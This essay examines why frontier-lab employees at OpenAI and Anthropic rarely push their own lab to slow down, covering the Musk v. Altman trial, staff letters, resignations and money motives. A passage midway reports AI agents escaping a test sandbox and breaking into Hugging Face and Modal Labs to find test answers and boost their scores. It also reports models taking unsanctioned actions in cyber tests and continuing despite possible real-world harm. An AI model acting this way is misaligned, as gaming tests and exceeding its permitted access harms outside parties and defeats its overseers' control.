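OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity is so broad that no single decision can clearly violate it. At the trial, both sides claimed the mission as their own. Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control the company and pass that control to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

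Witnesses also disagreed about what the mission needs. Campbell granted that commercial AI products require massive computing power of the kind Microsoft supplied, but told the jury that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The Charter's claim about the cutting edge implies that it is needed. One of OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked Schizer whether there was any part of the mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more money if the board had done its job. Sutskever took the most flexible view, testifying that "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

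If he is right, leaders can change the board, the ownership or the cap on investors' returns without failing the mission, because nobody has written down what would count as failure. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause under a stated condition, so everyone could see when the company dropped the promise. The trial did not lead to a stricter definition of OpenAI's mission. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk knew about the plans for a for-profit arm and sued too late.

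Leaders also know more than the people who might contradict them, and at OpenAI those people sometimes included the board. Toner told the jury about Altman's "pattern of behavior" and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about what Altman told them and little confidence that they knew enough to make good decisions, Courthouse News reported. Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Toner, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Toner has also said the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

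If directors who were entitled to the facts could not get them, a researcher on one team had little chance of getting them. After the dismissal, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and saying, "There's been an evil coup," a claim most of those employees had no way to check.

Altman's critics did not have all the facts either. Sutskever got most or all of the screenshots in his memo from Murati, and did not check several of her accounts with the people involved. One accusation concerned the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but when lawyers asked him two years later whether the model had gone through that review, he didn't know. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

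Some critics claim that a lab's safety research also strengthens its leaders because the research is real. Employees who see talented colleagues working on alignment conclude that the company takes the danger seriously, even if the findings never change a release date. OpenAI's history gives this some support. By the end of 2024 it had dissolved both the superalignment team and Campbell's team, which prepared for the risks of AGI. Campbell had watched the company turn from research towards products. The two teams had given worried staff a reason to trust OpenAI, but they could not stop the company from closing them.

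Defenders of the labs can reply that staff who raised safety concerns have changed release schedules, as they did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Astra. Those two cases show that safety work sometimes affects the schedule, but not how often. An employee could check this at her own company by asking which release dates the safety team has moved, and by how long. Safety research can also make models less dangerous without delaying them. Campbell herself said that xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's.

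Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its mission. The trust generally elects a majority of the board, while a company made up of the seven co-founders was to hold 50.1 per cent of the votes once Anthropic listed its shares, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *Anthropic Files for Nasdaq IPO* (2026). If the directors it elected ever dismissed Amodei for neglecting the mission, they would face the same problem as OpenAI's directors. Whatever the formal rules, the dismissal would probably last only if enough staff believed the directors' account of the mission rather than his.

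### Loyalty and gratitude

Research on ordinary workplaces suggests that belief in an employer may not be enough to make people act badly on its behalf. *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) reports two field studies that surveyed hundreds of anonymous workers about unethical acts that help an employer, such as lying to placate customers. The surveys also measured how strongly people identified with their organisation and how strongly they believed in repaying good treatment. The researchers were surprised to find that strong identification alone did not go with more unethical acts, according to BYU News' *Why employees do bad things for companies they love*. People who identified strongly with their employer were more likely to do such things only if they also believed strongly in repaying good treatment. The surveys relied on self-reports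 and show an association, not a cause.

Later findings are mixed. *Doing Bad Things for Good Reasons* casts doubt on the link between identification and unethical acts, while *Re-examine the influence of organizational identification on unethical pro-supervisor behavior* cites several studies that support it. The latter paper also distinguishes helping an organisation from helping a boss, since an employee who covers up her supervisor's mistakes takes away the organisation's chance to correct them.

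Signing the OpenAI letter was not unethical, so these studies bear on it only indirectly, but they suggest that gratitude may have mattered as well as belief. OpenAI had treated its staff well, and many probably credited Altman with that. If the directors were right about him, his staff were defending him against the only people with the power to correct him.

### Money, peer pressure and hiring

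Staff also had a lot of money at stake that weekend. OpenAI was preparing to let employees sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that reportedly valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and without its staff the company would have been worth very little. OpenAI's investors were also trying to bring Altman back, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

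In a 2024 podcast, Toner said staff sided with Altman partly because of the coming share sale, and partly because they loved their teams, feared for their jobs and cared about the work. She said they were also afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate. Toner had lost her board seat because of the letter, so she had a motive to play down the signers' sincerity, but she did not claim that money was their only reason.

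Money and belief both gave staff a reason to sign. Microsoft publicly offered to match their pay if they moved there, but they would probably have lost the share sale. An employee who cared only about money therefore wanted Altman back at OpenAI, and so did one who cared only about safety and reasoned as Campbell did. If both kinds of employee were equally likely to sign, the 747 signatures should not change an outsider's estimate of how many staff were mainly after money.

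Sutskever's motives are easier to judge. He once turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, and by May 2026 he valued his stake in the company at about $7 billion. He had argued for Altman's dismissal shortly before a share sale, which suggests that money was not his main concern. In his deposition he said he had not been worried about losing his equity, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what he thought it was worth at the time. So it is fairly believable that he signed to save the company. But his case may not be typical, since few of the other signers were co-founders and none had voted to dismiss Altman.

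Peer pressure probably added signatures. The total rose by about 250 between Neowin's report and the end of Monday, and later signers knew that hundreds of colleagues had already signed, as in Glover's spirals. A letter with names on it also exposes the people who don't sign. In the end only 23 didn't, and they would be working for Altman if he won. Someone with doubts had little reason to hold out, because 746 signatures would carry the same threat as 747. Peer pressure explains the last few hundred signatures better than the first few hundred, since somebody had to sign first. The directors would have learned much more about what their staff thought from a secret ballot.

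Labs also hire people who already believe in the mission. OpenAI had recruited this way since its launch, and Campbell said that the mission had drawn her to the company. Hiring can therefore explain why so many employees cared about the mission before they arrived. But it does not explain well why 97 per cent took the same side. The directors also claimed to speak for the mission, so a company full of believers might have split. Belief could have produced near-unanimity only if staff also thought that OpenAI would collapse without Altman.

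OpenAI's exit terms explain why some former employees kept quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to equity, although his signature was on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released former staff from the terms.

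These terms probably had little to do with the letter of November 2023, because most staff would have learned of them only on leaving. They did affect what the remaining staff heard. People who resigned because they had lost faith in OpenAI's leaders were well placed to warn their former colleagues, but until May 2024 they risked losing a lot of money if they did. The terms therefore discouraged informed criticism of the leaders' account of the mission.

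Anthropic's staff may have even more to lose than OpenAI's did in 2023. The company listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares on offer, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026). Those shares were worth about $2 billion, so existing shareholders kept nearly all of their stakes. If a public resignation lowered the share price by 1 per cent, the company would lose about $15 billion in value, and the colleagues who stayed would share the loss.

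An employee who plans to give her shares away still has a reason to want a high share price. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity. Forbes put Amodei's fortune at $19.8 billion at the listing price, so if nearly all of that is Anthropic equity, he would keep about $4 billion and give away about $16 billion. He presumably thinks the recipients will do a lot of good with the money, so he would see a fall in the share price as harming them too. Staff who intend to donate their shares could feel the same way without thinking of themselves as greedy.

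The wealth can't have created the belief, at least among Anthropic's founders. They left OpenAI, and argued for working at the frontier in *Core views*, years before Anthropic was worth anything like $1.5 trillion. But the money may help preserve the belief. An employee who joined for the mission in 2022 and has begun to doubt it has far more to lose now by acting on her doubts.

### How to tell money from belief

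Money does not silence everyone who loses faith in a company. Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's exit terms, and said that the equity he was prepared to lose by doing so made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. To learn how many people money does silence, researchers would need to know how many others lost faith and kept quiet.

The timing of criticism could roughly indicate whether money discourages staff from speaking out. If resignations and public complaints cluster just after staff become free to sell their shares, money was probably holding people back. If they follow accidents and broken promises, changes in belief are the better explanation. Anthropic's listing gives researchers a chance to check this over the coming year, though they would have to allow for accidents that fall near a date when staff can sell shares.

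Comparing labs would also help. Meta has offered some of the largest pay packages in the industry and says little about safety when it explains why it should be at the frontier. If its researchers are as unwilling to slow their company as Anthropic's are, pay and ordinary loyalty may be enough to explain the reluctance, and the "better us" argument may add little. But people who see no danger in AI are more likely to take a job at Meta, and they have no reason to want any lab to slow down. A fair comparison would match researchers at different labs who think an AI catastrophe is equally likely.

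The 2018 protests at Google are a partial test of whether money keeps staff on their leaders' side. Google's employees were well paid and many owned shares, yet thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a military contract, and won, so high pay alone doesn't stop staff from opposing their managers. But the contract was small for a company of Google's size, so the protesters risked little of their own wealth.

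An anonymous survey could separate the motives more directly. Researchers could ask lab staff to imagine that the board had dismissed their chief executive for misleading it, and that colleagues were collecting signatures to bring him back. They could tell a random half that they had already sold their shares at a good price, and the other half that the sale was due next month. If those still waiting to sell were more willing to sign, the difference would measure the effect of money. The researchers could also vary whether colleagues would see who had signed, to measure peer pressure, and whether most of the staff had promised to stay under a new chief executive, so that the company would survive without the old one. People who still wanted him back in that case would be showing loyalty to him or trust in his judgment.

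No such survey of frontier-lab staff is known as of early December 2026. The labs could run one, but employees might not trust their employer to keep their answers anonymous, so an outside body would probably have to do it.

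## When staff act anyway, and what they ask for

In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless the company brought back its chief executive. No group of lab employees has publicly made a threat on that scale to slow a lab down. But some have criticised their employers under their own names, and a few gave up a lot of money to do it, so not everyone who hears the "better us" argument stays silent.

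If the argument discourages staff from weakening their own lab, it should discourage some actions more than others. An employee who believes it can still ask for a slowdown that binds every lab, because no lab would then lose its place to a more careless one. She can also embarrass her managers over issues that have little to do with the race, such as a military contract. She should be most reluctant to ask her own lab to slow down alone. Anyone who wants that has probably stopped believing the argument and may well have left the lab. The best-known letters and resignations since 2024 allow a rough test of these predictions.

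| Date | Who acted | What they asked for | Would granting it set back their own lab alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, leaving OpenAI | Freedom to criticise the company, and more effort on safety instead of stronger models | Yes, the change of effort would |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, leaving OpenAI | That OpenAI put safety ahead of products | Yes |
| June 2024 | "Right to Warn": 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Protection for staff who speak out about risks | No, it applied to all advanced AI companies |
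| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, leaving Anthropic | Nothing specific | Not applicable |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, leaving OpenAI | That OpenAI not rely on advertising in ChatGPT | Yes, in revenue |
| February 2026 | "We Will Not Be Divided": almost 1,000 Google and OpenAI staff | That both companies refuse the Pentagon's terms | No, if both refused |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier": 1,134 staff of several labs at launch | US support for international tools to slow AI development | No |
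| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic | Agreements between US labs to limit their pace | No |

The letters' signers did not ask any single lab to slow down, and the demands that would have hurt only one lab came from people who were leaving it. The list is short, though, and weighted toward cases that made the news. It leaves out staff who objected privately and got what they wanted.

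### Three letters

The signers of "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", published on 4 June 2024, mainly wanted to be free to speak. They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They asked companies not to use confidentiality agreements to block criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels failed. Any company could have agreed to all of this without delaying a model. Agreeing would have embarrassed OpenAI most, because Vox had revealed its exit terms only weeks before. Kokotajlo, who had refused those terms, was among the signers.

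In February 2026 the Pentagon was seeking from Google and OpenAI the permissions that Anthropic had refused to give. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", staff at Google and OpenAI asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put the number at almost a thousand. The count rose with each report, so the last figure is the safest for the total.

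The signers wrote that the Pentagon was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," and that this works only if staff don't know where their counterparts stand. Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, staff who think this way want their company to refuse if they are sure that the other will too. Suppose Google's staff assign a value of 3 to both companies refusing, 2 to Google accepting, and 0 to Google refusing alone. They should then want Google to refuse if the chance that OpenAI refuses too is more than two in three. This can work without a law if each company has good evidence of what the other will do, and a letter with names from both provides some.

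But employees don't sign the contracts, so Google's executives could learn from the letter what OpenAI's staff wanted but very little about what Altman would do. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and in late April Google agreed to let the department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Fortune (2026). xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar contracts, so the Pentagon would have had other suppliers even if Google and OpenAI had both refused.

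*Pacing the Frontier* attracted the most signatures, with 1,134 when it came out on 28 July 2026 (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,386 by a later count (Infobae, *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes*, 2026). Its signatories asked for the tools to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause", only the option of one (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

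Employees risked little by signing this letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both backed its aim in statements to CNN, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, so their employees could ask Washington for it without opposing their employer.

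Comments in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* show that the signers also disagreed about what they wanted. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the letter's website that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that people must coordinate to survive.

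In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz praised the drafting for allowing this range of views, since people could sign without believing it was time to slow down. He also took the letter as unmistakable evidence that many lab employees are terrified of what may happen next. Gao's comment fits that description but Sawyer's doesn't, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many staff are frightened.

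John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs may need to coordinate. He wanted them to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. The signers of the February letter had thought common knowledge was missing. People at rival labs could now see that they had the same worry, and so could their chief scientists, several of whom had signed. Within seven weeks Pachocki and Amodei had both called for slower development in their own names, though the events of that summer might have led them to do so anyway.

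### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

On 21 July, a week before the letter came out, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs. The agents were looking for the answers to a test of hacking skill so they could raise their score. Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". According to a source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the incident had started a broader shift in how the labs thought about building larger models safely. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI company Every, said researchers were worried because the problem seemed more widespread than they had first thought.

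The shift had probably begun earlier. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to slow down. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, said attitudes among the people he knew at the labs began to change that month as they saw more persistent and capable models in internal tests, according to International Business Times UK. This is thin evidence, since Curran was describing his own acquaintances, but it fits how quickly more than a thousand people signed a letter one week after OpenAI's disclosure. The organisers had probably begun collecting support before the disclosure.

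The break-in and the disclosures that followed made it harder for staff to see escaped agents as hypothetical, or as the fault of one careless company. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cyber tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute may have tested one model more than the other, so the totals don't prove that Mythos 5 behaves worse.

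According to *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and published a fuller account of four incidents on 9 September. The company found that Claude had discounted signs that it was on the real internet, and that some models had continued even though they might be doing harm. When researchers told Mythos 5 plainly that its actions were affecting the real internet, it mostly stopped.

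Staff asked for more after these incidents. In 2024 they had wanted protection for people who speak out. By July 2026 they wanted the means to slow the whole field, and by November some of them wanted to stop training. The companies changed less. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, five weeks after it disclosed the break-in. OpenAI paused training on 20 September and resumed on 1 October, Infobae reported.

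### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he had resigned and was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His posts spread much further than similar earlier warnings, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

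He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and his sharpest phrase was about Anthropic's staff, who "believe no one else will act responsibly". He called the race they had accepted a "hubristic gamble" that people should not launch "from a private company's Slack", its internal chat system, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*.

Coxon was describing the "better us" argument, and he accepted much of it. He told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he did not think it was cutting corners on safety, as Gonzales recounts. But he worried that this would change. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He added that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which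 could help to justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh made a similar complaint in December. In the two-lab example, Coxon agreed that A was safer than B, but he left because he expected race pressure to make A more dangerous.

Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he told Axios that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is a good answer to people who think warnings from lab staff are marketing. He still held equity in OpenAI, so attacking it put some of his own money at risk, but he gave up much less than Kokotajlo had been prepared to lose. He had also been at Anthropic for only four months, and a colleague of four years might have been more attached to the company and found it much harder to leave.

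He ended by asking researchers at the labs whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", and whether they would keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) described this as a call for other staff to rethink their work. The call was mild, since he did not tell them to resign or to refuse any particular task.

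Coxon also asked the companies for less radical changes than his description of them might suggest. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between US labs "more viable", and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. He suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by agreeing limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He had given up on Anthropic, but he didn't disagree much with its policy. The company told WIRED that it, too, favoured legally enforceable ways for competing developers to coordinate.

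Nolan wrote that this time, unlike before, people who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about what staff believed, and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve the problem. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only ways to "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

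Hubinger and Marks both embarrassed their employer while it was preparing to sell shares, so their posts took some courage. But at Anthropic it isn't disloyal to say that AI might kill everyone, because the company's case for existing starts from that fear. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) notes that some critics suspect the labs of using such warnings to raise their valuations. It would have been much harder to write that Anthropic should delay its next model while OpenAI carried on, and neither man did so in those posts. Later that month Hubinger wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", but he was quoting his chief executive's essay with approval.

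When a company explains its mission by pointing to the danger of AI, staff may therefore find it easier to talk about that danger, since leaders do so themselves, but harder to ask the company to fall behind, since its lead is supposed to be the remedy.

### Staff who want to stop training

By late November some staff wanted to go further than the letters had. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem. Others doubted this and said companies should stop training new models entirely.

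Staff were also debating a less drastic option, in which companies would keep their best models for internal use and sell products built on them. A lab that did this would lose some revenue but keep its place in the race, because its researchers could still use the models to build the next ones. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is right about agents that break out during tests, as the unreleased agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Stopping training would deal with that danger, but a lab that stopped alone would lose its lead, which is the outcome that people who make the "better us" argument most want to avoid.

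Mills' sources therefore matter a great deal to the question, but she does not report how many of them want to stop training, or whether they would want their own company to stop if the other carried on. The second detail matters because an employee who wants all the labs to stop can still accept the "better us" argument, while one who wants Anthropic to stop while OpenAI keeps training must have rejected it, or must think OpenAI would follow Anthropic's example. Some of the sources worked outside the two companies, and all were anonymous.

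Several frontier lab employees, who had reasons for not giving their names, told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Her article appeared five days after Anthropic listed its shares. That morning the shares fell below the offer price for the first time, in premarket trading, International Business Times UK noted. The fall may have had nothing to do with the article, but anyone at Anthropic who had thought of speaking openly could see how large a loss colleagues might blame on them.

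A congressional committee could call the sources to testify and ask them whether their own company should stop first. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act.

The companies replied by citing steps they had already taken. Anthropic cited its pretraining delay, which it had disclosed to investors in October, so the article can't have caused it. OpenAI cited new safety requirements that could slow its releases. According to Infobae, it had said on 18 November that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. Neither announced that it would stop releasing new models.

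### Where serving staff draw the line

Current staff sometimes oppose only their own employer. After Google made its deal with the Pentagon, more than 600 employees signed an open letter against it, and staff at Google DeepMind moved to form a union, Fortune reported. OpenAI and xAI had already signed similar contracts, so these employees were asking Google to give up work that its rivals would keep. In December 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees warned anonymously that their company's AI would do "staggering damage to democracy, our jobs, and the earth" (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). OpenAI's staff got Brockman to drop part of his political plans.

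These cases show that a mission does not always keep staff obedient. Employees at Google and OpenAI, which both have a "better us" story or something like it, were willing to make their employer lose money or political influence. But their demands would not have delayed a leading model. Amazon's staff attacked their company's AI work more broadly, which may have been easier because Amazon has not built its identity on being the careful lab.

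When employees have helped delay a model, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Astra, they have done so inside the company, without having to argue that it should give up its place in the race. That may be why they succeeded, and why people who believe in the company's mission were willing to try.

Nobody in these cases refused to work. A refusal by researchers at one lab would be the clearest counterexample, because it would set back only that lab, but its strength as evidence would depend on which lab it was. Someone who called on OpenAI's staff to withhold their effort could still accept the "better us" argument, if she thought Anthropic was more careful and would benefit from OpenAI's delay. It would be much stronger evidence against the argument's influence if Anthropic's staff withheld effort from Anthropic.

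The preference for joint demands is weaker evidence of that influence than it appears. Coxon had rejected his company's reasons for racing but still asked for agreements between labs, because he saw that one company's withdrawal might achieve little. An employee who cares only about her shares would also prefer a slowdown that leaves her company's place unchanged. So people who believe in the mission, people who have stopped believing in it and people who never cared about it could all sign the same letter.

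Some people who want their lab to change leave because a company is unlikely to keep an employee who attacks it in public, not because they have lost faith in it. Kokotajlo said that while he worked at OpenAI, he urged Altman to move effort from stronger models to safety. He left when little changed, and outsiders heard only about his departure. It is hard to know how often this happens. Axios' *What if they're right?* (2025) counted at least 10 people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns by June 2025, compared with the thousands who stayed.

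Until 2026, most public criticism from departing staff concerned OpenAI, while Anthropic largely avoided it, as Nolan noted. Anthropic's stronger mission narrative may have kept its staff quiet, or they may have had less to complain about, as Coxon, who knew both companies, believed. OpenAI's exit terms must have silenced some of its critics until May 2024, so the real difference between the two companies may have been even larger. Sharma, Coxon and Zarkesh all left Anthropic in 2026, the year it dropped its pledge to pause and sold shares to the public, but three departures are too few to show whether those events caused them.

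### The mission as a standard against leaders

A mission narrative can also push staff to act despite the personal risk. If a lab has promised to put safety first, an employee who thinks the chief executive is moving too fast can say that he has broken his word, whereas at an ordinary software company she could only say that she disagrees. Colleagues who joined the lab because of the promise may side with her.

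Before he co-founded Anthropic, Amodei judged OpenAI's Microsoft deal by the company's Charter. When he and his colleagues left in 2020, OpenAI lost people who had built its language models, which probably set it back more than any staff letter has. But they still believed that a careful lab must be at the frontier, so the company they founded became a strong competitor to OpenAI.

Leike followed a similar path. He led OpenAI's superalignment team until May 2024, when he resigned and wrote that safety had come second to products. Within weeks he had joined Anthropic, and he later signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee. A rival with the same mission is the natural place to go for someone who judges leaders by the mission. His departure hurt OpenAI, but he kept working in frontier AI, whereas Coxon left it.

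The mission works best as a standard when it is written down and someone outside the company can enforce it. In April 2025 more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, wrote to California's attorney general about OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. They called the plan a "palpable threat" to the nonprofit's mission (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). They were asking an official to restrain OpenAI alone, and none of the letters from serving staff in the table did that. They could ask because OpenAI was founded as a charity, and the attorney general supervises charities. The next month OpenAI said that its nonprofit would keep control. It had been talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so the letter was at most one influence on that decision.

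Sharma had a vaguer standard. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that he had been at Anthropic since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025. His work included defences against the use of AI to make biological weapons. In his farewell letter of February 2026, quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that he planned to write poetry. In the published extracts he named no decision that Anthropic had got wrong, so his former managers had no specific criticism to answer and his colleagues had no specific change to demand.

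Hitzig, who left OpenAI that same week, objected more specifically to advertising in ChatGPT, where people confide things they might tell few others. Her complaint was about how OpenAI made money rather than how fast it built models, but she too was judging the company by its promise to benefit everyone.

Coxon objected to Anthropic's mission itself, because he did not think a private company should be taking that gamble. He did not accuse the company of betraying that mission, and he would have had a reason to leave even if Amodei kept every promise he has made to his staff.
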